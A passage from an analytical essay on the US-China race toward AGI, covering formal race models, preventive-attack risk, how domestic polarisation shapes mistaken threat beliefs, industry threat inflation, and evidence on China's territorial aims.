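Nobody has tested any of these models on states. Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to illustrate their model and did not look for cases that might refute it. A few exercises with people playing officials come closest to a test. In those described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025), participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is what the models predict for people who think the prize is large, but the participants'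 choices put no real country at risk.

The results of these models depend heavily on several assumptions. One is that safety slows a team down. If safety work also makes an AI more useful, a leader that overestimates its lead gives up less by being careful. Abraham and colleagues also mention that rushing could cause small accidents that turn the public against AI. The more careful country might then finish first.

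Another assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests endanger everyone too, and neither side knew its capabilities, both sides took less care.

Most of the models also assume that both sides hold the same beliefs about the prize and the danger. Abraham and colleagues say they left out differing perceptions, and Armstrong and colleagues left out false beliefs. The above results on false beliefs therefore come mostly from small changes to models built for other purposes.

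Different assumptions can also reverse a result. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead makes a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a later model by Stafford and colleagues, in which the race unfolds over time and a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. The United States and China have a good deal of enmity, so it matters which model is closer to the truth.

Nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into the units these models use. A lead of four or five months could be 0.05 or 0.5 on Armstrong and colleagues' scale. So the models can show whether a mistaken belief leads a state to take more or less risk, but not how likely a disaster is.

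### Preventive attack

Katzke and Futerman think racing is dangerous partly because it could start a war. They begin with two assumptions that people who want to race usually make: that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and that governments know it. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear ones.

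They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. But a project of that size would be very hard to hide.
- China thinks it can still win. But then the race is close, and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

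If China can steal American work, the United States can't keep its lead, but if it can't, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think that even if the United States won the race, the few people controlling a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

By their argument, beliefs about position also matter because a follower that thinks it is close will keep racing, while one that thinks it cannot catch up has more reason to attack. An American president who convinces Beijing that China is hopelessly behind may therefore discourage it from competing but also make it more desperate. If the claim were false, the United States would be risking an attack without having the lead.

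#### How likely is an attack?

Rendall and colleagues think that fear of a rival's decisive advantage has led states to start wars, but they give several reasons to doubt that it would do so in an AI race. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless computer research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very fast. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

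*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, set out the conditions that would make a preventive attack more or less likely. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considered three scenarios and judged war unlikely in all of them. It also found that a state was more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

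That finding complicates Katzke and Futerman's warning, which is mainly about an attack by the state that is behind. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works, and AGI might help it attack with fewer losses. It could also misjudge how long its lead will last. If Norland wrongly thinks that Sudria is a month from matching its AGI, it may start a war to protect a monopoly that would have lasted for years.

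The newsletter Import AI concludes from RAND's work that a race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Explaining the technology to them could therefore make an attack more likely. But leaders who don't believe in powerful AI are less likely to take precautions against losing control of it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter each other from seeking a decisive advantage by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that mutual sabotage was a stable outcome in a formal model, but that adding pre-emptive strikes made the situation less stable.

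The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. It adds that AI development has no obvious point at which to attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. These objections are strongest against a large bombing campaign and weaker against cyberattacks, which are cheaper and easier to deny. Poor intelligence also does little to prevent an attack, since a government can start a war over a mistaken estimate.

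In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that reaching AGI sooner could make the world more stable. She thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is itself the danger, because governments that can't tell who is ahead are likely to miscalculate. Her argument works if AGI makes the balance of power clear when it arrives. That seems doubtful, since analysts' estimates of who is ahead and by how much already differ by months, even for models that anyone can test. If RAND is right about monopolies, the arrival of AGI could also begin the period in which an attack is most likely.

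## Does domestic unity or polarisation make the mistake more likely?

Formal models of an AI race usually give each state a single set of beliefs. Real governments contain officials who disagree, and democratic ones also face an opposition that wants to replace them. A mistaken belief about the race is more likely to survive if none of these people notice the mistake, or if nobody listens when they point it out. National unity and polarisation could each make this more or less likely.

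### How politics could help or hurt

Unity can silence the people who would catch an error. In October 2002, a year after the attacks of 11 September, 29 of the 50 Democratic senators joined all but one of the Republicans in authorising war with Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. But unity can also mean that a president's opponents won't call him weak, which makes it easier for him to wait for better evidence during a scare and to make agreements that other countries expect to last.

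President Obama concluded the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran without bipartisan support. During the talks, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal, and President Trump did withdraw from it. The political scientist Rachel Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, points out that a sceptical legislature normally helps a negotiator, because the negotiator can say that it will ratify only a better deal. That works only if some deal would satisfy the legislature. An agreement with China not to sprint to AGI would raise the same doubt in Beijing about whether the next US president would keep it.

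Polarisation can make parties compete to look tough, as Kennedy did when he campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Myrick argues in Review of Democracy's *When Democracies Start to Self-Destruct* that politicians in very polarised countries try to mobilise their own supporters instead of winning over voters in the middle. If those supporters fear China, a politician gains little by telling them the danger is smaller than they think. Yet polarisation can also block a mistaken crash programme, because a gridlocked Congress may not fund it. The same gridlock could stop the country from responding to a rival that really was racing.

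More criticism is not always more useful, either. Suppose Norland's government warns that Sudria is racing, and half of such warnings are false. The table shows what a citizen should conclude when the opposition objects.

| Opposition | Objects to false warnings | Objects to true warnings | Chance that a warning is false, given an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Independent | 60% | 10% | 86% |
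| Hostile | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Criticism from the opposition informs citizens only if the opposition objects more often when the government is wrong. An opposition that almost never objects, or that objects to nearly everything, gives them no information.

### Do foreign threats unite Americans?

If a foreign enemy unites a country, a mistaken belief in a race could silence the critics who might have corrected it. Some American commentators hope that China's rise will unite the United States. Myrick tested this idea in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), distinguishing disagreement about policy from affective polarisation, the dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties.

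Her first study covered speeches in Congress between 1873 and 2017 about 30 countries that had triggered a security crisis for the United States. She trained a program to guess each speaker's party from the words alone. If the parties talked about a country the same way, the program would be right only half the time. Across 71 crises, its accuracy hardly changed. The estimated effects were between 0.04 and 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much something typically varies), and most could have been due to chance. Crises seem to have brought the parties slightly closer in the early twentieth century, but they no longer do.

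The second study used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012. Myrick used the gap between the parties' approval of the president as a proxy for affective polarisation. The gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during a crisis, but half of that effect had disappeared by the next survey, usually a week or two later. Polarisation in Congress mattered much more. When it was one standard deviation higher, the approval gap was 0.75 standard deviations wider.

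For the third study, in June 2019, she surveyed 2,500 American adults. A fifth of them read nothing. The rest read a summary of an American intelligence report on China's military growth, spying and ability to attack power grids. Some were told that it came from non-partisan experts, others from the Trump administration. Some versions added a warning about a coming "ideological battle" over democracy and human rights.

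Reports from the experts brought Republicans and Democrats closer on whether China was a threat. Compared with the gap among people who read the experts' version, the gap was about three times as large among those who read nothing and six times as large when the report came from the Trump administration. The administration's version made Republicans more worried but did not change Democrats' minds. The gap in support for using military force against China also roughly doubled, widening by about nine percentage points. No version made supporters of the two parties like each other noticeably more. The difference between people's ratings of their own party and the other fell by one to three points out of 100, which could have been chance.

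In September 2023, Yeung and Xu's *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?* repeated the experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and added a warning from the Biden administration. This time the source of the warning made little difference. People in both parties became more willing to raise military spending, restrict scientific exchange, cut trade with China and subsidise strategic companies. No warning significantly widened the gap between the parties on any of these policies, and the one from Biden narrowed the gap on scientific exchange by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the warnings did not significantly reduce any of four measures of affective polarisation.

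Yeung and Xu think the results differ from Myrick's because the parties had come to agree about China in the meantime. People in both parties who read no report saw China as more of a threat in 2023 than their counterparts had in 2019. A Democrat who already saw China as a threat could accept Trump's warning without trusting him.

A more frightening threat may do more to reduce polarisation. *Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) reports several experiments that described a Chinese threat in dramatic detail, with pictures. The threat alone did not reduce polarisation, but it did so significantly when people also learned that policymakers in both parties agreed about the danger. The same combination made people more willing to break the usual rules on the use of force against China. This is some evidence for the darker view of unity, since a public united by a false alarm might also accept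 a reckless response to it.

The United States therefore looks both united and polarised. Its parties agree that China is dangerous, but their supporters still dislike each other. Pacific Forum's *What US national (dis)unity means for China policy* notes that anxiety about China has risen in recent years as American society has become less cohesive. The timing doesn't show that either caused the other, but it does show that people can distrust each other at home and still fear the same foreign rival. The chance of a mistake about China probably depends more on agreement about China than on whether Republicans and Democrats get on.

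### Do rivals take advantage of American divisions?

American officials often warn that polarisation encourages the country's enemies. If they are right, division at home could turn a rival that wasn't racing into one that was. In *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (2024), Myrick and Wang looked for this effect in two ways.

In a March 2022 survey of 2,046 adults in mainland China, half the participants first read four illustrated screens about America's political divisions, adapted from articles in the *People's Daily*. The two halves then gave almost identical answers about how assertive China should be towards the United States, including on Taiwan and the South China Sea. Reading about the divisions also didn't lead people to expect a weaker America.

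Myrick and Wang then examined how eight rival governments, including those of China, Russia and Iran, treated the United States in the 60 days on either side of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They used 1,553 events, scored from −10 for fighting to 10 for full cooperation, and compared this treatment with how the rivals treated other countries. Hostility towards the United States rose slightly, mostly in the form of criticism and mockery, but the rise was statistically significant only over the first five and ten days. By 50 days after the attack, the rivals had become slightly more cooperative, perhaps because they did not want to provoke a new president.

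Two months is too short to detect a decision to start an AI programme, which might take years to show. The Chinese survey also measured the public's wishes rather than the leaders' plans. Still, the results give little support to the fear that a divided America invites aggression. Some Chinese analysts instead conclude from those divisions that American politicians will use China as a scapegoat. That belief would give Beijing another reason to dismiss American warnings about AI as a ploy.

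### Agreement and accuracy

None of these studies tests whether unity makes beliefs about a rival more accurate. The warnings in the experiments by Myrick and by Yeung and Xu came from real intelligence assessments, and no participant read a false one. Democrats who accept a warning from Trump become better informed only if it is true, and otherwise they adopt a mistaken belief.

Myrick found that the American parties' language about foreign crises differed little in the first decades of the Cold War and began to diverge in the 1970s. American estimates overstated Soviet missile numbers during the "missile gap" and understated them in the 1960s, both when polarisation was low. The exaggerated forecasts of the 1970s came as polarisation rose. Three errors can't settle much, but low polarisation did not keep the estimates accurate or push the errors consistently in one direction.

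Partisanship probably weakens one common check on governments. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to judge how a president had handled an imaginary crisis with an adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half Donald Trump. People tended to approve of the response if the president came from their own party and to disapprove of the same response from the other party's president. Such voters resemble the hostile opposition in the table, and their complaints give a president little evidence about whether the policy is wrong.

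Agreement can also be weaker than it looks. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022. They asked how threatening people found the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of ports, railways and other projects abroad, and how they interpreted Chinese attempts at reassurance. They found only weak evidence of the consensus on China that people in Washington take for granted. In their view, assuming one discourages debate and encourages groupthink.

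The survey did not ask about AI, and opinion may have hardened since. But it suggests that a mistake could last if most officials privately have doubts about a race and don't speak up because each thinks the others are certain. A government's choice of advisers also matters. Lin and Ralston cite earlier work suggesting that security specialists, who tend to think in terms of rivalry between great powers, see China as more threatening than specialists on East Asia do. A government that relies mostly on security specialists for advice on Chinese AI will therefore hear more alarm than one that also asks people who read Chinese policy documents for a living.

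### Where the American parties agree on AI, and where they split

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, warned in 2016 against ceding leadership in AI to China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes both, along with President Biden's farewell address, in which he said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, describes a long bipartisan tradition of persuading through fear, which all three were continuing.

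News coverage had prepared voters in both parties for the message. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a study of CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020, found that both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Fox more often described threats to the United States, while CNN more often described threats to other countries and international institutions.

The parties disagree about what the race requires. According to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, Republicans mostly cite the race to argue for fewer rules. They have also cited it to support coal power, faster permits, and environmental waivers for mineral refineries. Democrats cite it to attack the Trump administration for selling chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of treating export controls as negotiable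 in trade talks.

The dispute over chips also divides Republicans. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it "nonsensical" to give China any advantage, and supported a bill that would require a way to verify the location of certain chips. The White House prefers to spread American technology. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the consensus that had put security ahead of chip sales was breaking down by late 2025.

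This dispute could help to correct errors about position, because each side has a reason to check the other's figures. Supporters of sales say controls push China to build its own chips. David Feith, who wants to keep the controls, cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output of advanced AI computing capacity will be only 1 to 2% of the United States' output. If the estimate is right, China's own chips are a distant threat and selling American ones gives away a large advantage. Analysts can check the estimate against what Huawei actually produces.

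The parties do much less to check whether China is racing at all, since both gain from saying that it is. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, complained in January 2026 that colleagues kept repeating the need to win the race without offering a strategy, but he did not question whether China was racing.

Politicians who suggest cooperating with China can expect attacks. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports. The change of president in 2025 did lead the government to reconsider the belief that AGI might be close and decisive. Many of Biden's advisers had held this belief, but Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The new administration dropped much of the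 old argument for racing but continued to race, and redefined winning as getting the world to use American technology.

### How companies have used the China argument

Industry has used talk of an AI arms race to resist regulation since the mid-2010s, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace the practice in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), and one of them set out much of the evidence in *Transformer*.

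Some companies that warned of Chinese competition in AI stood to gain government money. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

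Companies have used the same argument against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In comments to the Trump administration, which was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," said Samm Sacks of New America, who called this an open secret in Washington.

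*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found a contradiction in the industry's case. Witnesses described AI as inevitable, but also as so fragile that strict rules could stall it. The study argues that linking AI with American values such as democracy and openness made the technology harder to criticise.

#### Selling a threat and believing in it

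The political scientist Jack Snyder gave a general account of such campaigns in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He asked why great powers so often expand until they provoke more enemies than they can handle, and argued that particular groups gain a great deal from expansion while everyone else shares the burden. No group is strong enough to get its way alone, so they trade support, and the resulting programme is larger than any of them wanted. They then sell it to the public as a matter of national survival.

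Germany before 1914 was one of his main cases. The navy and heavy industry wanted battleships, which alarmed Britain, while landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. By supporting each other's demands, these groups helped turn both countries against Germany.

The American politics of AI looks similar in some ways. Laboratories want fewer rules, defence contractors want orders, and coal producers want power stations to stay open. Each can support the others by agreeing that the country is in a race. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use talk of a race to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits.

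But the coalition disagrees about the most important policy, which is whether to sell chips to China. Nvidia wants to sell them and Anthropic wants to stop the sales, and each says its policy would help America win. In Snyder's account, the groups in such a coalition avoid conflict by giving everyone what they want, which isn't possible here. The disagreement gives each side a reason to expose the other's exaggerations.

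Many people who make the China argument also believe it, as Transformer acknowledges. Some have no obvious commercial interest in it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about global catastrophes, funded two of the research institutes that influenced Biden's chip controls. But it had also given OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic, so it is not entirely independent of AI companies. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism.

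Financial interest can't show whether someone is sincere. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Someone who believed his argument would make those investments, but they also give him a reason to want others to believe it.

Threat inflation, or presenting a foreign danger as greater than the evidence supports, can be sincere. Snyder thought that leaders who sold such stories often came to believe them, or found that the next generation did. A claim also isn't false just because a company profits from it. If China were racing, the same companies would run the same advertisements, so the advertisements are almost no evidence of what China is doing. In a review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks report that critics accuse its promoters of exaggerating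 Chinese capabilities as well as of serving commercial interests. Establishing the exaggeration requires evidence from China, even if the commercial motive is proven.

### The president and the voters

Snyder expected democracies to be better than most governments at stopping this kind of overreach, because voters who pay for a programme can object to it. In the autumn of 2026, American leaders and voters gave different signals about AI.

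President Trump changed his tone on the dangers of AI several times. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed robust regulation, Bloomberg reported.

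His view of the danger changed, but he kept returning to the lead over China. This suggests a president can become more worried about AI without questioning whether there is a race. His changing statements also make American policy hard for Beijing to predict, since an official there could find a quotation from that autumn to support almost any forecast.

Voters, meanwhile, turned against the data centres that a race would need. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

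These votes don't show that Americans reject the idea of a race, because a person can want the country to lead in AI without wanting a data centre next door. The measures also appeared in places where people were already upset. National polls show weak enthusiasm more than disbelief. In a RAND survey in spring 2025, 37% of respondents called American leadership in AI "critical". In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 80% were concerned about AI and 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities. Roll Call reports both polls, along with an NBC News poll in which a third of voters said neither party would handle AI well.

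The gap between leaders and the public is mostly about costs. Dan Cassino, who runs a university poll in New Jersey, thinks talk of a race with China could make data centres more acceptable to Republicans. But he noted that politicians had made a similar case for accepting higher energy prices during the war with Iran, and most voters weren't persuaded. Voters who object to the costs could slow a mistaken sprint without correcting the belief behind it. They would also slow a justified sprint just as much, and Aschenbrenner fears that complacency and slow permits would have that effect.

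### How China corrects its mistakes

China has no opposition party to challenge claims about the United States, and people who criticise the leadership in public take a serious risk. Power has also become more concentrated under Xi Jinping. If he believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, few people could tell him otherwise.

Some disagreement does reach print in careful language. Myrick and Wang describe a speech in which a former Chinese ambassador to Washington warned against fighting "a war of anger". Chinese political and diplomatic circles took the speech as criticism of the government's hard line. The *PLA Daily* articles that Takagi read also discussed the weaknesses of military AI openly, but the debate there was about methods. It is much safer for an officer to write that battlefield data are unreliable than that Xi has misjudged the Americans.

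Public opinion might not help even if officials listened to it. According to research cited by Myrick and Wang, officials do respond to it under some conditions, but the government has relied more on nationalism for support as economic growth has slowed. Respondents to Myrick and Wang's survey wanted, on average, a somewhat more assertive policy towards the United States. Public pressure could therefore make it harder for officials to drop a false alarm.

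China is better placed than the United States to correct mistakes about technology. American investors have mostly bet on training ever larger language models, while Chinese researchers are more divided. Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think that true AGI would have to interact with the physical world. Chinese companies and provinces are following different approaches, so the country is less likely to depend entirely on one that fails.

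Waste can also become visible. *China's AI Strategy* (Balavadze, 2026) describes a correction of the glut in data centres. An empty data centre loses money, and somebody eventually has to explain why. If Beijing misreads Washington, a province suffers no such loss that would reveal the mistake. A Chinese chip company may even profit from it, because fear of American restrictions brings the company subsidies and customers. Snyder's theory applies to that company as well as it does to Palantir.

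Competition among provinces can also hide errors. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report record harvests. The government took grain from the countryside on the basis of those reports, and famine followed. Officials who compete to satisfy Beijing will correct its beliefs only if Beijing rewards accurate reports. If ministries judged provinces by their progress towards AGI, some provinces would probably report progress they hadn't made, and Chinese leaders could overestimate their own position.

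China has one advantage once its leaders recognise an error. They can change course without winning a vote, and their commitment to an agreement with the United States would not depend on the next election. But they could abandon the agreement just as easily, and no opposition or free press would reveal it.

### What would settle the matter

Historians could extend Wohlstetter's check of American forecasts to other weapons and rivals since 1945. Myrick's analysis of speeches could then show how closely the parties agreed about each rival at the time. If errors were larger in years of close agreement, that would support the fear that unity silences critics. The researchers would need to allow for changes in technology, since satellites improved the estimates regardless of whether the parties agreed. They should also include missed rivals, or they would count the mistakes that unity makes worse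 but not those it prevents.

An experiment could isolate how agreement or disagreement between political parties affects officials' belief in a report that a rival is racing to build AGI. All the officials would see the same evidence, but half would read a report that the evidence supports and half an exaggerated one. Researchers would tell some officials in each group that both parties accept the report, some that the parties disagree, and the rest nothing about the parties' views. If agreement raised belief in both reports equally, unity would be making officials more confident without making them more accurate. If disagreement made them doubt the exaggerated report more than the sound one, it would be helping them recognise exaggeration.

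Repeating the experiment with Chinese officials would be much harder. Outsiders could instead watch what happens to Chinese experts who publicly question whether the United States is racing. If those experts keep their posts and continue to publish, their government has at least kept a way to find out if it is wrong about the United States.

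## Would China use AGI to conquer territory?

China could be racing to develop AI, and even winning, without intending to conquer anyone. Yet officials who say that the United States must win the AI race usually believe that China would use a decisive advantage against other countries. People fear a Chinese victory for several different reasons, and evidence that supports one fear may not support another.

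### What a Chinese victory could mean

If China built AGI first, it might:

- seize Taiwan, which the People's Republic has claimed since 1949 but never governed
- seize other land or sea that it disputes with its neighbours
- conquer countries on which it has no claim
- dominate other countries without annexing them, for example by controlling technology they depend on
- make the Party's rule at home secure against revolt and foreign attack

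A government that represses people at home doesn't necessarily want to rule foreigners, though warnings about China often go from how it treats its own people to Americans losing their freedom. If China used AGI only to secure the Communist Party's rule, Chinese dissidents would lose a great deal. Foreign governments would also lose the chance to overthrow the Party, but that matters mainly to people who hope to use an American lead in AGI to do so.

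### China's record of compromise and force

People who doubt that China wants conquest often point out that it has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. They also note that China spends about 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces, half the American share, and promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

These facts are weaker evidence than they seem. The count of bases leaves out the outposts China has built on disputed reefs, because China considers them its own territory. China's military budget is a small share of its economy, but the economy is so large that the budget comes to almost $300 billion a year, more than a third of what the United States spent in 2023. China can also concentrate its forces near home. Its promise about nuclear weapons required no sacrifice, and it could break that promise with few consequences.

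China's border disputes are better evidence, because China had something to gain by force in them. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes since 1949, of which China had settled 17. China offered substantial compromises in most of the settlements and usually received less than half of the contested land. It compromised in eight disputes during the 1990s, when its power was growing quickly.

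Fravel attributes this to China's internal problems rather than to goodwill. Most of the disputes were along land borders, next to regions where ethnic minorities lived and the Party's control was weak. China tended to compromise when it faced trouble at home, such as the revolt in Tibet, the failure of the Great Leap Forward or separatist violence in Xinjiang. It gave up land in exchange for help, such as a neighbour's promise not to support rebels.

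China also sent troops into Korea in 1950, attacked India in 1962, clashed with the Soviet Union in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. In 1950 and 1969 it was fighting nuclear powers much stronger than itself, so its leaders have sometimes accepted enormous risks. China gained little territory from these conflicts. Fravel (2008) found in *Power Shifts and Escalation* that China had used force in six of its 23 disputes and had seized little land that it did not already hold.

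He found that China usually fought when its position in a dispute was getting worse. By position he meant how much of the contested land it held and how well its forces could reach the rest. A government that expects to be stronger next year can wait, so it has less reason to fight now than one that expects to be weaker.

If Fravel is right about both patterns, a stronger position through AGI would remove China's usual reason for using force. But if AGI also made the regime safe from rebellion, China would no longer need its neighbours' help, and so would lose its usual reason to compromise. It might keep all its claims and wait for the neighbours to give in. An American lead in AGI would be dangerous because China might fight if it saw its position over Taiwan or in the East China Sea weakening.

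China has attacked countries it doesn't border, although some of its defenders say it never has. Its Mongol rulers sent fleets against Japan and Java, and a Ming dynasty fleet later captured a king in Sri Lanka in the early fifteenth century. In 1974 the People's Republic took islands in the Paracels from South Vietnam, with which it had no land border. Even if China had only ever attacked its neighbours, that would be little comfort, since a state can conquer much of the world by taking one neighbour after another.

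#### The turn to the sea

Fravel's two studies end before China became more assertive at sea. Fravel (2015) later wrote in *Things Fall Apart* that China's good relations with its neighbours had begun to unravel as it pressed its maritime claims. China had kept its dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands quiet until 2010, but escalated it after Japan detained a Chinese fishing boat that year, and again after the Japanese government bought three of the islands in 2012. Fravel (2016), in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands*, thought this fitted the older pattern, since Japan's actions had challenged China's already weak position.

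Zhang (2019) found that China used military coercion in the South China Sea in the 1990s, stopped using coercion from 2000 to 2006, and resumed it after 2007. Since then, China has mostly used non-military means, such as economic sanctions, even though its navy is much stronger than in the 1990s. Growing strength has therefore made China more willing to press its claims, but so far not more willing to use military force.

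### What Chinese leaders say about their aims

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, used a computer to analyse 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi Jinping's speeches. They looked at how Chinese officials use three phrases, which translate as "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China's aims are clear, long-standing and limited. China wants to keep the Party in power, settle its borders, hold or recover what it regards as Chinese territory, and trade with everyone else. Most of these concerns date back at least to the nineteenth-century Qing dynasty, and they found no sign that the list had grown with China's power.

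One objection is that a government planning conquest would not announce it. Kang and colleagues reply that these are at least the beliefs the Party wants its people to hold. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending the study, adds that a message taught to 1.4 billion people becomes hard to contradict. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, answers that China's leaders may still believe something different from what they want their people to believe.

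Peaceful language is weak evidence of peaceful intent, because aggressive states often use it as much as peaceful ones do. Imperial Japan said it was freeing Asia from Western empires, and other conquerors have said they were recovering lost land or reuniting a people. The study's best support is therefore that China's behaviour on its land borders largely matches what it says.

*Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) is a set of published replies to the study. One letter argues that the study overlooks China's clashes with its neighbours, and that even if China's goals have stayed the same, it now acts more often and takes more risks because it is stronger. Another points out that Chinese officials usually criticise the United States through euphemisms, which a search for the country's name would miss.

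Rush Doshi, who helped run China policy in the Biden White House, made the best-known case that China has larger aims in his book *The Long Game* (2021). Working from Party documents, he argued that China first tried to blunt American power, then built up its own power in Asia, and since about 2016 has been trying to "displace the United States as world leader". If he is right, Beijing wants much more than Kang and colleagues believe. But a country can displace the world's leading power without annexing territory, so his evidence is mostly relevant to whether China seeks domination without conquest.

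### Was past restraint only weakness?

In 1895, the United States had a small army and rarely acted outside its own continent. Three years later, it took the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico from Spain. The argument from this example is that countries become aggressive once they are strong enough, so China's restraint so far is no evidence of how it would act with AGI. A patient government that expected to grow stronger would also behave well in the meantime, whatever it planned to do later.

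Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Does China Want?* similarly compares China with Germany before 1914, which also grew rich quickly, built up its forces and challenged the leading power. It argues that China's armed forces are larger than survival requires, because its nuclear weapons already protect its independence.

The American comparison is less apt than it first appears, because the United States was already conquering the territory within its reach before 1898. It took about half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s and fought Native Americans for land throughout the century. By 1898 it could also conquer places further away. China has been able to attack its weaker land neighbours for decades, but has mostly settled its disputes with them instead.

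That is evidence against a general desire for land, but it doesn't show what a Chinese leader would do with the power to take a large, valuable country without risking disaster, since none has ever had it. The American record after 1898 may be a better guide. As the United States became far more powerful, it relied less on annexation and more on bases, alliances, loans and, at times, the overthrow of governments it disliked. A dominant China might also find those methods easier than annexation.

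### Why Taiwan is a separate case

Taiwan is the only possible target that Beijing openly says it may take by force. According to *Taiwan in the Chinese Imagination, 17th-19th Centuries*, the island first became an imperial possession in 1683, when Qing forces defeated loyalists of the previous dynasty there. Japan ruled it from 1895 to 1945. Kang and colleagues list it among places "the rest of the region has agreed are Chinese", but this goes too far, because many governments acknowledge Beijing's claim without endorsing it. Whatever Taiwan's legal status, most Taiwanese do not want Beijing to rule them and would regard taking the island by force as conquest.

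Beijing's behaviour towards Taiwan fits Fravel's account. It seems to act when it fears that Taiwan is moving permanently out of reach. China started major crises in 1954, 1958 and 1995, though it wanted the island just as much in the years between. In 1995 and 1996 it fired missiles into the sea to frighten Taiwanese voters away from a president it suspected of favouring independence.

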